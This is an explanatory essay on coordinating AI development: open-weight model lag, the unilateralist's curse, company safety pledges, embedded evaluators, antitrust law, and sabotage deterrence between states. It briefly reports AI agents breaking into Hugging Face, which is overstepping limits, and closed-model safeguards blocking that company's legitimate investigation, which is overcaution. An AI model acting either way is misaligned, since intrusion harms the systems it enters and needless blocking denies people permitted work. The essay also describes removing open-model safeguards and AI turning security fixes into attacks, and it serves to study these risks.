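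The most capable models are closed, so the leading developers can keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation for a while. How long depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind. The table shows estimates of this lag from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and from the research group Epoch AI.

| What the estimate covers | Lag of the best open-weight models | Published |
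|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months | July 2026 |
| Long attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Almost 7 months | July 2026 |
| Hacking ability (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests open models have caught up somewhat. But Epoch AI estimated the lag in general capability at about 3 months in October 2025, and its May 2026 estimate was slightly higher. The real gap may also be larger than these figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos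 and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM series, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek's models. Dawn describes France's Mistral as largely alone among Western companies in championing open weights, but OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google DeepMind released those of Gemma 4 in April 2026 with restrictions on the model's use. Several companies in at least three countries can therefore decide to release weights, and a firm that keeps its best model closed cannot stop another from publishing a comparable one a few months later.

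Governments have done little to slow such releases. In July 2026 Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies wrote to US policymakers asking them not to prohibit open weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic also opposed a blanket ban. Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов* ("The Victory of Open Weights") reported that on 4 August the US government limited its new checks to closed frontier models, exempting open models, including foreign ones. Open models therefore face fewer federal checks than closed frontier models, even though no one can reverse their release.

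### Why well-meaning developers disagree about release

There is a serious case for publishing a model's weights. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, which some safety research requires. Users can run it privately, adapt it and rely on it without the developer changing it or switching it off. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, safeguards on Anthropic's closed models blocked its work as a suspected attack, so it used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

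Publishing a model's weights can also spread power, because no single company then controls who may use the model. Stanger's complaint that Anthropic alone decided who could have Mythos would not apply to an open model. But a company that publishes weights also makes a large decision for everyone without asking them, and it cannot undo that decision.

The main danger is misuse. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot monitor their use or ban them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Supporters of openness answer that defenders can use the same tools. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that attackers adapt faster,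 since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change tactics in a week.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this disagreement by asking how soon each group would get a comparable model if the developer withheld its own. In the main example, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43, because attackers are better at stealing or copying models. After one year, attackers would have a 61 per cent chance of having one anyway, and defenders a 50 per cent chance. Immediate release would raise both to 100 per cent, an increase of 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

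That favours release, but unskilled attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so they gain nearly the full 100 points. The balance depends on how much harm they would do, how much the defenders would prevent and how heavily one weighs an irreversible mistake. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The acquisition times are also assumed. Developers who care equally about the public could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the curse is strongest under those conditions.

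One of the four policies is a compromise that gives selected defenders access before a public release. Suppose a defender needs six months on average to put the model to use, and the public release comes after six months. With Commey's rate for attackers, the defender has about a 52 per cent chance of being ready before both the release and the attackers. The developer can't guarantee this head start, because another developer may publish a comparable model sooner. If that happens after four months, the defender's chance falls to about 42 per cent.

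### Talking, doubting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it.

The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This helps if they disagree because they know different things. But they may not know who else is able to act, and they may still disagree after a full discussion. Sometimes they can't share the evidence safely, because revealing it is the act in dispute.

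An actor can also correct its own judgment without talking to anyone. It can ask what the act is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it, since its own choice changes the outcome only in that case. In one example, good and bad acts are equally likely, and errors in the actors' estimates vary as much as the true values do. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. People rarely have such exact numbers, but a developer can still ask why no one else has published a model like its own. It may learn little about the danger from the answer, though, because a company that sells access to a closed model has a commercial reason to keep the weights to itself.

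Finally, the actors can let the group decide even if they disagree with it, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the curse, because one person's errors are no more likely to favour action than inaction. A majority vote is better because it also filters out individual mistakes. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

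*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes an agreed procedure in which a model is released more or less openly depending on how safe its developer has shown it to be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation of any model suspected of being able to help create weapons of mass destruction, and opposes promising in advance to release weights whatever the risk. Either procedure would work only if it covered every developer able to release model weights. If each country wrote its own, the same problem would arise among countries, because the most permissive one would decide for the rest.

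### The correct dissenter and the single veto

Deferring to the group goes wrong when the dissenter is right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have done good overall. They suggest that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that some unilateral action may have helped offset strong pressure to conform.

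*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that this pressure is still strong because dissenters can lose money, friends and promotions. It adds that good ideas are already hard to find without a general rule against acting on them, and recommends arguing about specific harms instead. This is a reasonable objection to applying the principle everywhere, but it is weaker where one mistake could be very large and permanent.

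In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions. A researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug does little damage, because many later tests can catch the mistake. Testing a model after it is published doesn't offer the same protection, because any flaw found would already be in everyone's copy.

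Who gets a vote also matters. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. If only companies that sell closed models voted on publishing weights, they might choose secrecy because it is more profitable. In 2013, Bostrom and colleagues raised a related worry that conformity could help already powerful groups act together, such as a cartel of mafia bosses.

Giving every actor a veto would stop the most optimistic one from acting alone, but it would let the most pessimistic one decide for everyone. The table is based on five hypothetical actors who each independently misjudge an act 10 per cent of the time.

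| Rule | A harmful act goes ahead | A beneficial act fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor can go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect the member's own interests, but others may reflect an honest judgment that the resolution would do harm. A state can also block a project without a formal veto, by sabotaging it. In the table, majority voting does best if allowing a harmful release is as bad as holding back a good one. If a harmful release would be permanent but a delayed one could still go ahead later, it makes sense to require more than a simple majority, even though this holds back more good releases.

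## Promises and shared standards among AI companies

AI developers have no vote on one another's plans. A company that wants its rivals to hold back can make a promise of its own, propose a standard for everyone or ask a government to impose one. The leading developers did all three in 2026, but outsiders can rely on some of the results much more than on others.

### What a promise needs

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gains one point by racing, so a promise to pace needs a penalty for breaking it. If others detect a breach with probability *q* and then impose a penalty *F*, a developer does better by keeping the promise when *qF* is greater than 1. The penalty must exceed 1 if detection is certain, and 4 if the chance of detection is 25 per cent. In an assurance game, a promise can work without a penalty as long as the other developer believes it.

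A promise also needs a measurable trigger, so that the company and its critics can tell when it applies. A company that promises to pause "if a model is too dangerous" will decide what counts as too dangerous after it has paid to train the model.

A developer that promises to slow down regardless of what its rivals do may end up worst off if they race anyway, and its managers will be tempted to break the promise. Promising to slow down only if rivals do too protects the developer, but if every developer waits for the others, nobody slows down. A promise among today's developers also doesn't restrain newcomers, who can catch up while the others hold back.

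### Safety policies that companies write for themselves

Company safety policies consist largely of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these commitments to an early version of a product, released to find its faults. He accepted that many were vague and came with little justification, but argued that rigorous risk assessment methods could take decades to develop. That is a good argument for starting early, but it also means that a company relying on a rival's commitments is relying on something the rival expects to revise.

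Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained an unconditional pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm.

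Both clauses make sense for a company that fears being the only one to hold back. But they make the policies weakest when the race is closest, which is when the race models predict that developers will cut the most corners. Under OpenAI's clause, the least careful developer can also lead a more careful one to loosen its standards.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish under it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, a developer can change its plan with little consequence beyond criticism, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

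### The employees' letter and the White House Accord

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

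The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or promise to do so themselves. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The letter fails every test of a promise, but it may still have been useful. In an assurance game, developers can keep racing because each doubts that the others would prefer to pace development. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help make the possible need for coordination common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that others do too. He also wanted the companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government became involved.

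The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, does contain promises. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical threats
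- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The signatories also agreed to meet to establish standards, and said it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

Under the Accord, companies are to check that their controls are "operating as intended", but it doesn't specify how much safety the controls have to achieve. A company with weak controls would pass if they worked as it intended. The Accord also doesn't specify a capability at which development must stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests.

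Seven companies had made similar voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. O'Brien and Miller observed at the time that those commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would carry it out or hold the companies accountable. The Accord at least calls for each company to find an auditor, but it still has no penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the approach as corporate self-policing.

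### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, two and a half weeks before the Accord, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must go beyond audits and slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or other dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believed that even an extra year or two of studying them would greatly reduce the risk.

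Anthropic's CEO proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Altman said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

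Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person team from METR had begun work. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. Some other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

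The arrangement could help with the problem of hidden models, since METR can see progress that rivals can't. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR used internal data and interviews with staff to find in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic let METR publish this awkward finding in the same month as its share listing, when investors were paying close attention.

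Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. But bank supervisors work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only report what it finds, and no law requires Anthropic to keep giving it access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and that some material will go unreviewed. He still thinks six are better than none, and suggests treating the arrangement as a pilot.

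### Anthropic's waiting period and delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the general call for pacing into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly AI could help to build its successors, and would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei as adding that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

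Under the limit on self-improvement, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and work on safety, security and alignment would be exempt. The wait would give people some time to study each model before it helped to build the next. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version on its own.

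Even the longer wait might gain much less time than Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan also used. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is short because researchers can keep working with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. On these figures, the 60-day wait gives about four months, compared with the year or two in Amodei's first essay.

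The result comes from a single model of takeoff that leaves out the rest of Amodei's programme. Thresholds that stop a company from training a more capable model could cause a much longer delay. The waiting period might also be worthwhile for the inspection alone, even if it hardly changed the date.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of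 one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Anthropic took these steps without asking rivals to match them first. Amodei thinks rivals may follow anyway. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators gives the idea some support, but evaluators are a much smaller burden on a company than a long delay would be. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic needs to stay near the front to have this influence, which also encourages rivals to build more powerful AI faster.

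### OpenAI's capability thresholds

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found more capable models harder to monitor.

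The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity on the text is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect model would score 1.

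OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. One attraction is that a developer can measure it during pretraining, before the model can do anything dangerous. It also changes gradually, whereas a model may suddenly go from failing a particular hacking test to passing it.

Perplexity depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Two companies can compare their figures only if they use the same text, correct for differences in tokens and make sure that neither model has trained on that text. A model can also become more dangerous without predicting text any better, for example through further training on hacking problems, better software tools or more time to work on a task. So a developer could stay within a perplexity threshold and still pass the level of danger that the threshold stands for. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations as well, and accepts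 that applying the standards will take judgment.

*People must remain in control of the future* gives no figure for any threshold and does not specify who would decide whether a company had adequate safeguards, or what would happen to a company that went ahead without them. OpenAI wants developers to work together on common standards, and says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Amodei is more specific about who would have authority, with Congress writing the rules and government agencies, or testers they license, applying them. That authority would require Congress to pass his plan and the president to sign it. OpenAI's plan could start sooner if the companies could agree and the law allowed them to.

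An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, made a more specific proposal than OpenAI's. If evaluations found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in one company's model, all frontier developers would pause certain research and development, so no company would fall behind its rivals by reporting a dangerous result. OpenAI makes a similar complaint about acting alone. It says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other developers were following comparable standards.

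The table compares the promises and proposals.

| | Measurable trigger | If rivals race anyway | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy | Thresholds that Anthropic writes | It need not pause without a significant lead | Anthropic, and METR since October | State penalties for breaking a plan published under SB 53; mostly criticism for changing it | Free to ignore it |
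| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thresholds that OpenAI writes | OpenAI may relax its requirements | OpenAI, with some outside testing | State penalties for breaking a plan published under SB 53; mostly criticism for changing it | Free to ignore it |
| Employees' letter | None | It asks for tools to pace everyone | No one | None | Depends on the tools |
| White House Accord | None | The commitments still apply | An auditor of each company's choice | Mostly criticism | Only six companies signed |
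| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new model that advances the frontier | The wait still applies | METR could | Mostly criticism | Free to ignore it |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | The delay still applies | METR could | Criticism, and legal risk if it misled investors | Free to ignore it |
| Amodei's proposed law | A new frontier model, or a capability threshold | The law binds US rivals too | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government can block a model | Bound if they build frontier models within US reach |
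| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Perplexity and other tests, with no figures yet | All developers should share the standard | Undecided | Undecided | Every frontier developer should join |

### What critics say about the delay

In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the software blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Nobody else saw the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough to begin. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because research on capabilities must wait while research on safety need not, and Anthropic decides which research falls into each category.

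There is some evidence that the delay is real. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. METR's staff can also check the start of training and the use of new models. But they could only confirm that Anthropic had followed its own definitions, and a company can honestly satisfy a loose definition. A written list of the security measures Anthropic must complete before training starts would be easier to check than whether the company is satisfied.

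A related complaint is that Anthropic gave up little by delaying. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Still, a sacrifice is convincing evidence of a company's motives only if an insincere company would be unwilling to make it.

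Anthropic also kept releasing models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so the releases did not break his word, but they brought in revenue, some of which can pay for the next model. Musk responded to the first essay by saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back what they deployed. Withholding models from the public would not by itself slow research inside the company, however. If the main danger is AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic's delay to training addresses it more directly than Musk's suggestion would.

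Rivals were free to continue their own work during Anthropic's six-week delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's decision shows that a company may delay on its own for six weeks, but it gives little reason to expect a company to do so for a year while others catch up.

Others suspect that Anthropic wants rules because it is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that the company was winning the race when it called for the race to slow down, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said publicly that rules for laboratories with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei had not said how to keep regulators in check.

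Amodei does want government to regulate the industry, including Anthropic, which answers Karpf. Le Pogam's worry is harder to dismiss, because a large company can spread the cost of audits and evaluators over far more revenue than a small one. Smaller developers were already complaining in August that Washington was keeping its AI rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The waiting period might instead help companies behind the frontier. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own version does, a follower could use a new model at once while the leader waited. How much the law favoured incumbents would depend on where Congress set the thresholds.

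Some critics think the whole programme is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and everyone would lose its benefits.

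### Competition law

Amodei warned in his first essay that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is the main reason. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as those that fix prices or limit output, regardless of their purpose. They judge most others by weighing their harms to competition against their benefits to it. Victims of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

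If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might well treat the agreement as a limit on output. Antitrust authorities have acted against agreements to hold back technology before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

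The carmakers withheld something that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would say that their delay protected it. That argument may not help them in an American court. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not overrule Congress on the ground that competition was unsafe.

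Antitrust law still leaves companies considerable freedom to slow development. Anthropic's delay raises no antitrust problem because it involved no agreement with a rival. Developers may also lobby together for a law that slows them all, because the US Constitution protects their right to petition the government. A shared test for dangerous capabilities would be easier to defend than a shared release date, since companies could still compete to pass it first. OpenAI's proposed thresholds would resemble an ordinary technical standard if they worked as a safety test, but if they set a ceiling that no company could pass, they would limit what each could sell.

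Trump's signature on the Accord does not exempt the companies' meetings from the Sherman Act. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer does not stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection by giving companies a legal defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Congress could also write an exemption for AI safety. Amodei's legal waiting period would not need an exemption, because each company would be obeying a statute and would have no reason to make a deal with its rivals.

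## Rival states and the problem of trust between them

A legal waiting period in the United States would not bind Chinese companies such as DeepSeek or Moonshot. US officials who consider slowing AI therefore have to ask what China would do, and Chinese officials have to ask the same about the United States. A government has more to fear from falling behind than a company does, because a rival state with much better AI could use it to spy, coerce or fight.

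### Security that frightens others

Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* explains how states can threaten each other without meaning to. In a security dilemma, when one state takes steps to make itself safer, it makes other states less safe. Those states respond with similar steps, and all of them may end up better armed but no more secure.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours when defence is easier and looks different from attack. But if attack is easier and the preparations look the same, even peaceful states have reason to arm quickly and perhaps to strike first.

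AI makes it hard for a state to tell whether a rival is preparing to defend itself or to attack. The same data centre can train a customer service model or a military one, and a model that finds flaws in software helps both those who fix them and those who exploit them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called American AI companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials could see that lead as a threat and speed up their own work in response.

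### Promises about future power

Better information can ease a security dilemma, since two states that want only to be safe would relax if each knew this about the other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon described a commitment problem, which can remain even when both sides know everything. War is destructive, so two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep that settlement once it has the power to demand more. Its rival may therefore fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

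Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values a payoff in the next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now. The prize is then worth 10 in total. If they fight, each state loses 0.5 once, and the winner keeps the whole prize permanently. For a state with a 50 per cent chance of winning, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5.

If it keeps the peace instead, it can get at most the whole prize this period, worth 1. After that, its stronger rival will offer only enough to stop it from fighting. If its chance of winning falls to 10 per cent by then, fighting later is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, and the state fights now. If its chance falls only to 45 per cent, fighting later is worth 4 and peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so a peaceful settlement is possible. Fighting now and keeping the peace are worth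 the same when the chance falls to about 44 per cent.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the state's chance of winning fell from 50 to 10 per cent in equal steps over eight periods, it would never do better by fighting, even though it would end up just as weak. Slower AI development could therefore make conflict less likely, even if one side still came out ahead.

Greater losses from fighting have a similar effect. If the state lost 4 instead of 0.5 by fighting, fighting would be worth only 1 now, which the state could also get from one period of peace. Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China enormously damaging, so a commitment problem between them seems more likely to lead to less damaging measures, such as sabotage or trade restrictions.

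### How large a shift AI would bring

No one knows whether AI would shift power between states by five percentage points or forty. The shift could be large if AI sped up AI research so much that a lead of a few months kept growing. It would be larger still if AI let one state find a rival's missile submarines or disable the rival's missiles, because the rival could not then retaliate against a nuclear attack.

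There are also reasons to expect a smaller or slower shift. A government needs time to turn a better model into weapons, plans and trained forces, and its rival can copy or steal the technology in the meantime. By most estimates, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the frontier by only four to seven months. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. However, these gaps are weak evidence of what would happen if research became largely automated.

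Governments act on the shift they expect. In September, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier* (not the employees' statement of the same name). A leader who believes this and expects to lose is in the same position as the state whose chance falls to 10 per cent. If both governments expect to win, they have reason to race but not this reason to act early.

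### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to a decisive lead, or to losing control of its AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by using spies or hackers to disrupt training, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to seek dominance.

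Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, because data centres are easy to damage. They recommend making the arrangement more stable by stating clearly what would provoke sabotage, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

The threat works only if a rival notices the project in time, can stop it and is willing to accept the consequences. The government behind the project must also believe all this. Suppose a rival would notice half of all projects and stop half of those it noticed. A project would then have a 75 per cent chance of succeeding, and a government would hold back only if the harm from being stopped were more than three times the benefit of success.

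A rival's attempt at dominance is difficult to detect because satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. A breakthrough in algorithms might need no new building. False alarms are also likely if few projects are dangerous. Suppose one large project in 20 is an attempt at dominance, and intelligence agencies raise an alarm for 90 per cent of those attempts and 10 per cent of ordinary projects. About two thirds of their alarms would be false.

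Governments would also have to agree on a red line, the point at which sabotage becomes justified. AI improves gradually, so a state could approach almost any line in steps that each seem too small to fight over. A rival that waited for clear proof of a decisive lead might act too late, but if it set the line low, ordinary commercial work would cross it.

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Bombing a data centre is an attack on the country that hosts it, and a nuclear power would probably retaliate. Even successful sabotage may only cause a delay. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued its programme. A state that relied on sabotage might have to repeat it, risking retaliation each time. Its rival could also hide or fortify its data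 centres, which would give the first state a reason to attack before the work was finished.

The threat could still have some value if it encouraged openness. A government with no plan for dominance would have a reason to let inspectors confirm this, since a frightened rival might otherwise attack by mistake.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a state-level model to test the common claim that no state would gain by pausing. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause, and one of them then reaches superintelligence first. If that state raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that both states suffer a catastrophe. If it paused, there is no such risk, but pausing makes a state less likely to be first. Because one of the states always builds superintelligence, a "pause" in this model is closer to careful development than to a ban.

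A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs each state *C*. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

If the rival races, it does best to pause when

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Here *s*, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, is 0.85, and *P* is the state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The advantage from racing is *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where a higher σ means the outcome depends less on capability. The table gives the thresholds that follow from these formulas.

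| State's position | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 8.86 |
| Level, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | *C* above 0.81 | *C* above 5.91 |
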